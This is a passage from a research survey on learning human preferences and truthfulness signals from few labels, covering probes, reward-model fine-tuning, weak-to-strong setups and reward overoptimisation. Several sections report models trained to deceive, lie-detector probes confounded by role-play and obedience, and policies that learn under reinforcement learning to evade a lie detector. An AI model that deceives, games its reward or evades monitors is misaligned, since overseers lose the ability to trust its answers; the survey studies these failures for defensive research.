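In ICM, each example states a claim, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", for the model to label true or false. The claim's wording specifies what to judge and which label means that A is better, whereas CCS leaves open which of its two labels means true. ICM therefore relies partly on a description of what people want in place of labels.

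The experiments used pretrained Llama 3.1 models with no preference training, so earlier preference labels can't explain the results, though they might explain those of Maiya and colleagues. The table compares the accuracy of models fine-tuned on ICM's labels, models fine-tuned on given labels, and CCS probes.

| Dataset | CCS | ICM | Given labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematical solutions) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
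| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca (preferences) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

In the first two datasets, the labels are correct answers. On Alpaca, the given labels are about 2,000 human choices, each made by one annotator, and the test labels are the majority votes of four people. ICM's 2.5-point lead there could be partly chance, since the test has only 933 pairs, but even a tie would mean that the search had replaced the given human labels. The 53.0% for CCS is hard to distinguish from guessing, because it is the best result across all layers and both signs.

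Wen and colleagues also trained reward models from the pretrained versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet, and tested them on RewardBench. Reward models trained on 5,000 pairs labelled by ICM beat those trained on 512 pairs with high-quality human labels, by 15.2% for Haiku and 6% for Sonnet. ICM used about ten times as many pairs, but unlabelled pairs are easy to collect. With 5,000 human labels, the Haiku reward model was still slightly worse than the one trained on ICM's labels, but the Sonnet reward model was better on average. The gain for Sonnet came largely from two difficult parts of the test, where human labels raised accuracy to 66% and most of the other reward models were close to chance.

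An assistant trained with reinforcement learning against the ICM reward model matched, on average, one trained against the human-labelled reward model. The first assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. Another reward model, used in the production of Claude 4 Opus, scored both assistants, so the comparison can't rule out flaws that people would notice but this model would fail to detect.

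ICM fails when the target isn't salient to the model. Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which only one poem mentions the sun and labeled that poem the better one, but they asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, as one would expect, because mentioning the sun has nothing to do with what most writers mean by a good poem. Individual preferences often aren't salient either. ICM can find what people generally regard as helpful, but it can't find a particular user's hatred of bullet points unless the instructions mention it.

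*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) suggests a way to combine this kind of search with a few real labels. It treats coherence as a form of regularisation, with the pretrained model as the prior. Many sets of predictions fit a small number of labels, and the most coherent set is the one to which the pretrained model assigns the highest probability. On this account, training as a whole is semi-supervised, although the search itself uses no labels.

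### What a label still does

Even when a method learns mostly from unlabelled text, a label can determine the sign of a direction and help select among features that are equally salient in the model's representations.

Determining a direction's sign takes few labels. If the direction agrees with people's choices 70% of the time, a majority of 21 labels gives the right sign about 97% of the time. At 53% agreement, that falls to about 61%, but such a direction would be of little use anyway.

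Selecting a feature takes more labels if there are more candidates. In the example where tone varies more than quality, the first principal component is tone and the second is quality. If people's choices follow quality 80% of the time and are unrelated to tone, twenty labels will fit quality better than tone about 97% of the time. A probe with 4,096 weights to estimate would need far more labels, so it seems worthwhile to use unlabelled data to find a few candidate directions and the labels to choose one.

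Canavan and colleagues combined several label-free predictors, hoping that at least one had found the target. They also tried mixing label-free training with labels from an easier task, such as judging which of two numbers is larger. Both methods sometimes helped, but not reliably. A few labels from the target task itself might work better, since they would directly rule out distractors such as political leaning.

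The right direction also has to be among the candidates. The model surely represents whether a poem mentions the sun, but that feature may vary too little to appear among the first few hundred principal components. Someone who loves such poems would then have to fit a probe to the whole activation, which again means estimating thousands of weights from their labels.

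## Tests on data unlike the labelled data

Someone who can collect only 300 labelled pairs will usually take them from one place, such as a single product's chat logs, and then use the score on whatever people ask next. If the score does badly on these new requests, the model's activations may not represent the relevant feature. Or they may represent it, but the fit used a correlated feature that no longer predicts people's choices. Fine-tuning on the labels may also have damaged a feature that the original model had.

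A researcher can tell these causes apart by fitting a new probe to labels from the new data. If the new probe fails on the original model's activations, the feature is missing, or at least not linear. If it succeeds on activations where the old probe fails, the old probe learned a feature that was only correlated with preference in the old labelled data. If it succeeds on the original model but fails on the fine-tuned one, fine-tuning damaged the feature. Few studies make all these comparisons, so readers often have to infer the cause from partial evidence. New annotators may also have different preferences, in which case even a perfect model of the first group's preferences would lose accuracy.

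### Protecting features during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a reward model usually begins with a new reward head whose weights are random, so the first updates push the activations below it in fairly arbitrary directions. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, build on an earlier theoretical result that this can distort pretrained features and lower accuracy on unfamiliar data. They kept the language model's output layer alongside the reward head and trained both on the same activations, minimising

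(1 − α) · L_reward + α · L_text.

L_reward is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. In the simplest version, L_text falls as the network gives a higher probability to the preferred response, so the activations must stay useful for writing text as well as scoring it. The method needs no extra labels.

They trained reward models on either 40,000 or 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large preference dataset, and tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on two other benchmarks. The table gives percentage accuracy with the smaller training set, then with the larger one.

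| Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear head on frozen features | 63.9 → 63.8 | 68.6 → 66.4 | 68.2 → 69.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.8 → 72.1 | 70.3 → 73.4 | 69.1 → 71.2 |
| Ensemble of three fine-tuned models | 69.9 → 72.8 | 72.2 → 76.8 | 71.1 → 73.7 |
| Fine-tuning with the text loss | 71.5 → 73.2 | 78.7 → 79.8 | 73.0 → 73.4 |

The head on the frozen model did no better on data like its training data when it was given ten times as many labels, so the number of labels was not what limited it. Yang and colleagues conclude that the pretrained features are not good enough for preference learning, which would mean that the features the head needs are missing. Features from a different layer might have worked better, though.

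With 40,000 pairs, ordinary fine-tuning beat the frozen head by 4.9 points on Unified-Feedback, but by only 1.7 on HHH-Alignment and 0.9 on MT-Bench. Much of what it learned evidently applied only to the source of its training data. Adding the text loss raised scores by a further 2.7 points on Unified-Feedback, 8.4 on HHH-Alignment and 3.9 on MT-Bench. If ordinary fine-tuning damages features and the text loss protects them, the gains should be larger on unfamiliar data, as they were here. But the text loss also gives the network something extra to learn from each preferred response, which could also explain the gains, and no fresh probe was fitted to check which explanation is right.

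The benefit was also larger with fewer labels. When the training set was cut from 400,000 pairs to 40,000, the average RewardBench score of an ordinary reward model based on Mistral 7B fell from 76.3 to 68.2. With the text loss and a linear head, the score fell only from 79.5 to 78.3. The smaller set is still more than a hundred times the size of a 300-label budget.

Yang and colleagues then used reward models trained on 20,000 pairs to select responses from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and to train it. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied both the labels and the gold reward. In best-of-n selection with up to 405 responses per prompt, the 7-billion-parameter version with the text loss reached a gold reward of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary reward model. The difference was clearer with PPO, where training against the ordinary reward models lowered the gold reward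 while the proxy reward kept rising, whereas both rose with the text loss. The method also still worked well when a quarter of the labels were wrong. However, the gold model was trained on the same collection as the others, so these experiments can't detect a flaw shared by the whole collection.

### Labels from a weaker model

A more direct way to protect the features is to penalise changes to them. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026) tests this in weak-to-strong generalisation, where a small model labels data for a larger one. The small model stands in for people who have to supervise a system more capable than they are.

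The researchers used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, they trained a weak teacher on half of the training pairs and used it to label the other half with estimated probabilities. They then trained a stronger student on those estimates alone. The teachers had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the students 8 billion, and all were reward models fine-tuned with LoRA. The researchers tested each student on the other datasets in the same category, without giving it any examples from them.

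Their method, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the original strong model for comparison. For each response, the training loss becomes

preference loss + λ · average of ‖h − h₀‖² / d,

where h is the student's final-layer activation for a token, h₀ is the frozen copy's activation for the same token, and d is the number of entries in each. The average covers only the tokens of the response. With λ at zero, this is ordinary fine-tuning. With a very large λ, the final activations can hardly move and the student behaves much like a linear probe on the last layer.

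The table gives percentage accuracy for models trained on HelpSteer3, one of the helpfulness datasets.

| Model family and training | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, weak teacher | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Llama, ordinary student | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Llama, anchored student | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Llama, strong model on the dataset's own labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
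| Qwen, weak teacher | 75.7 | 59.4 | 67.4 |
| Qwen, ordinary student | 72.7 | 59.4 | 67.6 |
| Qwen, anchored student | 76.1 | 56.8 | 72.1 |
| Qwen, strong model on the dataset's own labels | 79.2 | 58.4 | 71.9 |

For Llama, anchoring closed the whole gap between weak labels and HelpSteer3's own labels on Anthropic Helpful, and about two-thirds of it on UltraFeedback. For Qwen, it helped on UltraFeedback, but on Anthropic Helpful the anchored student did 2.6 points worse than its weak teacher. Changing the strength of the penalty or the layer it applied to did not fix this. The strong Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels also did worse than the weak teacher there, so better labels for the same pairs would not have fixed it either. Training directly on Anthropic Helpful gave 71.3%, so a model of this size can learn those annotators' preferences, but training on HelpSteer3 apparently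 teaches it different ones.

Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and the two datasets' annotators had different instructions. People preferred the longer response in only 56% and 59% of pairs, so a preference for length, which Mukherjee and Sitaram's surface-confound score would detect, is unlikely to be the main problem. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't separate the effects of prompts, response styles and annotation policies.

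Across all datasets and both model families, anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other weak-to-strong methods. These comparisons are not independent, because two of the three measures give the same value whenever a student does at least as well as its teacher on the original data. One of the other methods often transferred well but lost a lot of accuracy on the data it learned from.

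On unfamiliar datasets, ordinary students were on average 6.37 points less accurate than a strong model trained directly on the dataset in question. Weak labels accounted for 1.15 points of this gap, which anchoring reduced to 0.23. The other 5.22 points remained even when the strong model learned from the original dataset's own labels. It is unclear whether anchoring could reduce this part too, because the models trained on the datasets' own labels apparently had no anchoring. Some of the loss might be damage from fine-tuning, and some is probably a real difference between what the datasets reward.

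Le and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had damaged their Llama students' internal representations by fitting linear probes to the students' frozen activations, using HelpSteer3's labels. On Anthropic Helpful, the probe reached 55.1% on the ordinary student and 60.0% on the anchored one. On HelpSteer3 itself, it reached 71.1% and 75.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore left preference information harder for a linear probe to read than anchored fine-tuning did, even on the training dataset. A probe on the original model would have shown whether that information was there before fine-tuning, and a probe fitted to Anthropic Helpful's labels would have shown how much of it could still be recovered on that dataset.

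Three simpler restraints on fine-tuning also improved transfer in the Llama experiment: early stopping, a smaller LoRA and a penalty on changes to the weights. With the weight penalty, the student beat its teacher by 9.0 points on UltraFeedback, compared with 7.9 with anchoring, but its lead on Anthropic Helpful was only half as large as with anchoring. The smallest of the three λ values tested worked best, so the best transfer required letting the activations change considerably. However, even the smallest dataset provided 3,931 pairs for the teacher and as many for the student. With 300 labels, a much stronger penalty or a frozen probe might work better.

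### Labelling unfamiliar data

In those experiments the weak teacher labelled pairs from a dataset it had trained on. Labellers also have to judge material they don't know well, like a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) simulates this by training the weak model on one kind of data and having it label another.

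Their image experiments are particularly useful for finding the cause of failure, because the strong model is a probe, meaning a linear classifier trained on a frozen network. On wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations, the weak model was 43.8% accurate. A probe trained on the weak model's labels reached 46.8%, while a probe trained on the true labels reached 94.8%. The network already contained the features needed for the task, and training could not damage them because the network was frozen, so nearly all of the failure came from the weak model's labels.

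On ordinary photographs from ImageNet, the same kind of probe improved on its labeller much more, from 54.9% to 66.8%. But on degraded photographs, the probe did worse than its labeller for 11 of 19 types of corruption, such as blur and noise. A probe can average out roughly random mistakes, but on unfamiliar data the labeller probably repeats the same mistakes, which the probe can then learn.

The RAVEN method uses several weak models and learns how much weight to give each one's labels. It starts with the examples on which they all agree, then alternates between updating the probe and updating the weights. In most cases the most accurate weak model ended up with the largest weight, although training used no true labels. On the wildlife photographs, using three weak models raised accuracy from 46.8% to 52.8%, still far below 94.8%.

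The effect on preferences was milder. Jeon and colleagues trained a weak model on helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF, had it label harmlessness pairs, and used DPO to train a policy on those labels. GPT-4o judged the policies. The win rate was 59.8% for the weak model, 61.4% for the policy trained on its labels, 64.0% with RAVEN, and 67.0% for a policy trained on the original human labels. When the weak model was trained on harmlessness pairs instead, the policy's win rate was almost the same, at 61.5%, though it had a third as many pairs to train on. So an AI judge's labels on unfamiliar preference data may still be useful, but several judges that make different errors would be safer than one.

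### A narrow preference that spreads

A model can also generalise too broadly from its labels. A language model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may begin to behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, show that it also occurs in reward models and that 1,000 preference pairs are enough to cause it.

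The researchers started with two Skywork reward models already trained on 26 million preference pairs. They fine-tuned these with LoRA for a single pass over 1,000 new pairs, which were all about medicine in one version and all about finance in another. Each pair contained sound advice and plausible but harmful advice, matched for length and hedging, with the harmful response labelled as preferred. A control version used 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the more polite one was labelled as preferred. The researchers then tested the models on pairs that a different language model had written. The table shows how often the Llama-based reward model gave the harmful response the higher score.

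| Test questions | Before | Politeness (medical) | Harm (medical) | Harm (financial) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 0% | 22% | 99% | 97% |
| Financial advice | 0% | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 13% | 97% | 100% |
| Relationship advice | 0% | 2% | 55% | 90% |
| Eight open-ended questions | 0.5% | 0.1% | 17% | 37% |

The reward model's preference for harm spread to nearly all advice but only partly to more distant topics. Across the seven kinds of advice absent from its training, it preferred the harmful response an average of 86% of the time after medical training and 97% after financial training. On the open-ended questions, which came from earlier work on emergent misalignment in language models, it still usually preferred the sound response, but the results varied greatly between questions. For a question about a husband, it preferred the harmful response 69% of the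 time after medical training and 90% after financial training. For one about interesting historical figures, it did so at most 3% of the time.

An ordinary benchmark would barely have shown the change. The overall score on RewardBench 2 fell from 83.8% to 78.5% after medical training and to 79.0% after financial training. Both scores were still higher than the other Skywork model's 77.9% before any fine-tuning. Safety scores dropped by 11.0 and 6.6 points respectively, which a developer could easily mistake for a normal side effect of specialisation.

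One reason for the spread may be that the labels never distinguished "prefer harmful medical advice" from "prefer harmful advice". Puri and Prakash cite research on language models which found that a narrow solution exists, but that the general one fits better for the same amount of change to the weights. A small probe with a penalty on large weights could favour the general solution for much the same reason, but Puri and Prakash did not test frozen probes. This tendency is useful when the preference is meant to be general, but it is a problem for someone who wants short answers about cooking and long ones about law.

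The politeness control is perhaps more relevant to ordinary users. This reward model was not trained to prefer harmful responses, yet it scored the harmful response higher in 9.5% of the advice pairs, up from none. The average gap between the scores of sound and harmful responses shrank from 37 points to 3. The angle between the activations for the two kinds of response, measured at the last token, fell from about 28° to 4°, almost exactly as much as with harmful training. When the activations were averaged over all the tokens of a response, the angle shrank much less, at least in the harmful versions, so much of the distinction remained in activations that the reward head does not use. The lost distinction looks like damage from fine-tuning, which a probe on a frozen copy of the model would avoid.

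Training on the harmful labels also rotated the activations for harmful responses until they were closer to the reward head's direction than the activations for sound responses were. The head barely changed. Fitting a new head to the original activations instead would have kept the old distinction between harmful and sound responses available for comparison.

### Truth across different kinds of statements

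Researchers often propose truth and honesty probes as part of a value signal, because people who disagree about style usually want correct answers. Truth is also easier to test than preference, because researchers can build test cases in which features that usually accompany correct answers accompany wrong ones instead.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgments. They also built two datasets of lies. In the sycophantic dataset, the model abandons its original answer to a science question after a supposed expert states a different view. In the expectation-inverted dataset, the model is prompted to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers count true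 statements as lies.

Within each domain, probes had an AUROC above 0.95. Probes fitted to any of the five kinds of statement also worked well on the other four, but they scored about 0.55 on both sets of lies, little better than chance. A probe fitted to the expectation-inverted lies scored 0.28 on ordinary statements, which is below chance, because its training labels marked some true statements as dishonest.

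A probe fitted to all the domains together did well on all of them, so the features it needed were present. The single-domain probes failed because the labels from one domain led each probe to a direction that worked in that domain and only some others. It is less clear that the joint probe detects truth, because a probe that detected only factual truth would get the expectation-inverted examples backwards. The joint probe must also be using something about the context.

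To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compare their weights w_A and w_B with a similarity measure that takes the test data into account:

w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)),

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. For example, suppose two probes both put a weight of 1 on a direction with variance 1, but one puts a weight of 3 and the other −3 on a direction with variance 0.01. Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, which suggests that they disagree. The adjusted similarity is 0.83, because the second direction hardly varies and so hardly affects either score. Across pairs of datasets, the adjusted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

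The activations in these experiments had 8,192 entries but an effective dimension below 100. This supports the idea that a small penalised probe has far fewer weights to estimate than it seems, and so may need fewer labels. Someone with labels from only one source can't use the measure as a warning, because computing it requires a second probe fitted to labels from the new data.

Post-training by the developers may have made transfer harder. Probes fitted to factual statements had an AUROC on sycophantic lies of 0.74 in the pretrained version of Llama 3.3 70B's family, 0.62 in the chat version, and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter chat model. Probes fitted to sycophantic lies still worked, so post-training had moved the information without erasing it. Galatolo and Beloucif suspected something similar for the preferences of unusual groups. In both cases, it seems worth fitting a second probe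 to the pretrained model before concluding that a feature is missing.

### Role-play and obedience

A probe can also confuse truth with following instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, some given as an ordinary assistant and some while playing one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, even if the character believes it. By this standard, a true statement is honest in any role, whereas Ying and colleagues would count it as a lie if the role called for falsehoods. Anyone labelling data for an honesty probe has to choose between these standards, and a probe fitted only to labels from ordinary conversations could follow either one.

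The researchers tested eight published probes. Most had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B when each answer appeared with its own prompt. In that setup, however, a probe could succeed by detecting whether the prompt described a flat-earther. In a stricter test, the researchers put both the true and the false answer after the same character's prompt.

They also built three datasets in which truth conflicts with a likely correlate. In one, earlier examples make the false answer more probable. In another, the character privately believes the false answer. In the third, only the false answer follows the instructions. The model is told to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama.

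| What the probe learned from | Each answer with its own prompt | Both with the character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| About 130,000 honest and dishonest replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Simple facts stated in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Simple facts, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

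The probe with by far the most training data did worst of these on the obedience test. In its data, honest replies apparently tended to be obedient too, and more data of the same kind would not have changed that. The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe, which uses simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, along with questions with an instruction in the prompt to answer wrongly. In those examples, the true answer is disobedient and improbable, so neither obedience nor probability helps to predict the label.

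Its perfect scores on the three conflict datasets are not surprising, since the researchers designed its training data to remove those correlates. The result on role-playing characters is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters. The list of correlates is probably still incomplete, because on Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three conflict tests but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

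### When the label and the instructed answer coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reduces the problem to a game with a single secret bit. For example, the prompt states that a flag is 1, and someone asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth, 1, and a rival the opposite, 0. If all the labelled examples involve allies, the true value and the prescribed answer always match, so fitting a probe to either one gives the same probe, however many examples there are.

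The two labels are always opposite for rivals, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1. In a Gemma 2 9B model that had learned through reinforcement learning to deceive every rival, the probe's AUROC at the last layer was 0.006 for truth and 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe fitted to both allies and rivals recovered the true bit perfectly, so the low AUROC for truth does not mean that the model had stopped representing the truth or learned to hide it.

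The mixed probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled ones with rivals, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The prompt also states the bit, so the model may just copy it forward. In a harder version where the model had to infer the bit, none of the training methods produced a model that lied reliably.

At earlier layers, the probe fitted only to allies also ranked the rival examples perfectly. This is consistent with Mallen and colleagues' advice to use the earliest layer that works well on the labelled data.

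Checking a probe on more data from the same source would not have exposed the problem. In another experiment, Jayabahu compared two probes on a Llama model instructed to deceive rivals. One probe came from the prompt being tested and the other from a slightly different prompt. Both were 100% accurate on new examples with allies. On examples with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other had 0.986.

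Preference labels have the same weakness when the better response also looks better to annotators, as in the example of the wine-stained jumper. A few pairs in which the better response looks worse would help a great deal. Suppose an expert labels ten such pairs, with an 80% chance of choosing the better response in each. The chance that the expert chooses the better-looking response in more than half of them is less than 1%. Ten labels is a small part of a 300-label budget, but choosing the pairs requires some idea of which correlate to test.

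The label-free probes of Maiya and colleagues transferred more evenly between datasets than their supervised probes. This is also reassuring only if the datasets break the correlations that matter, and a direction that represents what most people would approve of could transfer well to all of them.

### Probes in production

Developers already use readouts of internal activations on deployed models, mainly to detect misuse or misbehaviour rather than to learn preferences. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recommends saving activations to disk so that developers can train single-layer probes on a machine too small to host the whole model. Long inputs are harder because their activations don't fit in memory, so the training procedure alternates between datasets to keep the mixture from shifting within a pass. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) of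 Anthropic sees a growing need for methods that inspect activations directly, since newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic's production monitors build on tools that translate internal activity into text, unlike linear probes, and Lindsey considers these tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

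## Experiments that optimise a model against the learned score

When researchers use a probe's score to select a model's responses or reward them during training, the responses shift towards whatever the probe overrates. A probe that only monitors the model doesn't change its responses. Tests on fixed pairs, even unfamiliar ones, can't show how far the responses will shift under optimisation. To measure that, researchers have to increase the optimisation pressure gradually and keep checking the responses against a standard not used in the optimisation.

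### A reward model in place of people

People are too expensive for this kind of checking, because it takes many judgments at every level of optimisation pressure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced them with OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model, whose score served as the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, 10,000 of which they kept for testing. They fine-tuned proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000, optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one, and recorded the proxy and gold scores during optimisation. These models belong to the GPT-3 generation, so the exact numbers are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the design.

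The measure of optimisation is a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n selection, this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The average gold reward, relative to the starting policy, follows a different formula for each method:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α reflects how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β reflects how quickly overoptimisation reduces the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with n up to 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

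For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β. Suppose α is 1 for two reward models, but β is 0.25 for the better one and 0.5 for the worse one. The formula gives these gold rewards:

| n | KL divergence | d | Better reward model | Worse reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 | −0.52 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 | −1.84 |

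Choosing among 147 responses instead of 16 requires generating nine times as much text. It adds only 0.1 to the gold reward with the better reward model and eliminates the whole gain with the worse one. Someone with few labels has no good estimate of β, so a small n is the sensible choice.

These curves are averages, and results for individual questions are much less orderly. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a 12-million-parameter reward model chose among responses to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten responses, it picked "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, and the gold reward rose to 0.55.

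Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did for the same increase in proxy reward, so d can't be used to compare the two methods. In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, limiting the distance without improving the gold reward at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model, also over-optimise. The formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold reward.

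The fall after the peak shows that the errors of these reward models were not just random noise. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, a fixed share of every increase in the proxy would be a gain in the gold reward. If the gold reward and the noise had equal variances, that share would be half. Optimisation would then be inefficient but never harmful, as Young's model of AI feedback also implies. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those the reward model learned from, as happens when the policy keeps adding praise in the two-feature example.

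### Fewer comparisons, lower peaks

When Gao and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons, the policy reached a lower gold reward and overoptimised more. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. At 2,000, the average validation loss was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Training for four passes over the same 2,000 pairs lowered the loss only to 0.684 and did not raise the gold reward. One pass over 8,000 different pairs, which is the same amount of training, lowered the loss to 0.655.

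This threshold evidently doesn't apply to newer models, for which it would make 300 labels nearly useless. Galatolo and Beloucif's probes and LoRA classifiers were well above chance with 500 pairs, and Mukherjee and Sitaram's were with 256. The threshold probably reflects what GPT-3-era models had learned before fine-tuning. If so, it is somewhat surprising that larger reward models didn't cross it with many fewer labels. Gao and colleagues add that this weak effect of size contradicts other internal findings and may be peculiar to their setup.

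Beating chance is also much easier than withstanding optimisation. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of model size and amount of training data. If the same were true of probes, one could choose between a probe and a fine-tuned model by comparing their losses on held-out pairs. But all the reward models in that comparison had the same architecture and the same kind of training, and a probe could make errors on different inputs.

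In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and as few as 600 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and the gold reward. They fine-tuned all the weights of the proxies, which were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then selected from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached.

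For M comparisons, this peak closely followed a + b√(log M). The formula explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Under this formula, early comparisons raise the peak far more than later ones. Going from 600 to about 2,300 raises it as much as going from 47,000 to 257,000. A formula with log M in place of √(log M) fits almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

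The result for 600 comparisons may understate what a small labelling budget can achieve, because all 600 came from two prompts, with 300 pairs each. Aouad and colleagues added labels by adding prompts, so their curve combines the effect of more labels with the effect of covering more topics. 600 comparisons spread over 600 prompts might do considerably better.

They also prove an upper limit on the gain in gold reward:

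gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, σ is the spread of the gold reward, and p is the chance that any given response is a possible answer to the prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit. With 300 comparisons and p at 1%, this happens at a divergence of 1.95, or roughly best-of-18.

However, the proof assumes that the gold rewards of different responses are independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about any others. A probe relies on these rewards being related, because each comparison helps locate a direction that can also be used to score unlabelled responses. The limit therefore doesn't apply to probes, although the measured curve may still be a fair guide to how fine-tuned reward models behave.

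### A lie detector that guides cheap labellers

A small number of expensive labels can go further if they are used to correct a large number of cheap ones. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested such a scheme where ordinary labellers prefer false answers because they can't tell that the answers are false. For example, an annotator who believes that bleach is gentle on wool may prefer an answer that contains the same mistake.

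Cundy and Gleave's dataset has 65,000 examples. Each contains background information, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that contradicts the background information. They used 5% of the examples, with labels showing which answer was deceptive, to fit a linear probe to a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then ran this detector on the answers in the examples set aside for preference training. An expensive labeller reviewed the answers it flagged, and a cheap labeller judged the rest.

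A fixed rule replaced both kinds of labeller. It gave a reward of 1 to a truthful answer, 2 to a deceptive answer the detector missed, and −1 to a deceptive answer the detector caught. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these rewards mean that labellers choose an undetected deceptive answer over a truthful one 73% of the time and a detected one 12% of the time, though the paper gives 5% for the second figure.

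Cundy and Gleave trained policies on these labels with DPO and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. In GRPO, the policy generated several answers to each prompt, and a reward model fitted to the labels scored them. GPT-4o then judged whether each policy's answers to new prompts were deceptive. It judged 22% of the original model's answers to be deceptive.

With GRPO, the share of deceptive answers depended sharply on how many the detector caught. When it caught less than about 70% of them, more than 85% of the trained policy's answers were deceptive. The policy's share was 93% in one run where the detector caught 57%, and 8% in another where it caught 95%. With DPO, the share rose only gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed below 25% at realistic levels of accuracy.

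The GRPO result is worrying because the policy must have learned to favour answers that the detector misses. Suppose a policy always lies but doesn't favour lies that the detector misses. If the detector catches a share t of the lies, the policy's average reward is 2 − 3t, which is less than the reward for honesty once t exceeds one third. A detector that catches 57% of lies should therefore make honesty the better strategy by a wide margin, yet the policy became deceptive. It had no direct access to the detector, which read a frozen model's activations and influenced only the labels.

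DPO probably did better because it learns from a fixed set of answers. Cundy and Gleave point out that GRPO lets the policy try many answers to the same question and learn which ones score well. This suggests that the DPO training on probe labels by Galatolo and Beloucif, and by Mukherjee and Sitaram, put relatively little optimisation pressure on their probes, so a probe that worked in those experiments might fail under reinforcement learning.

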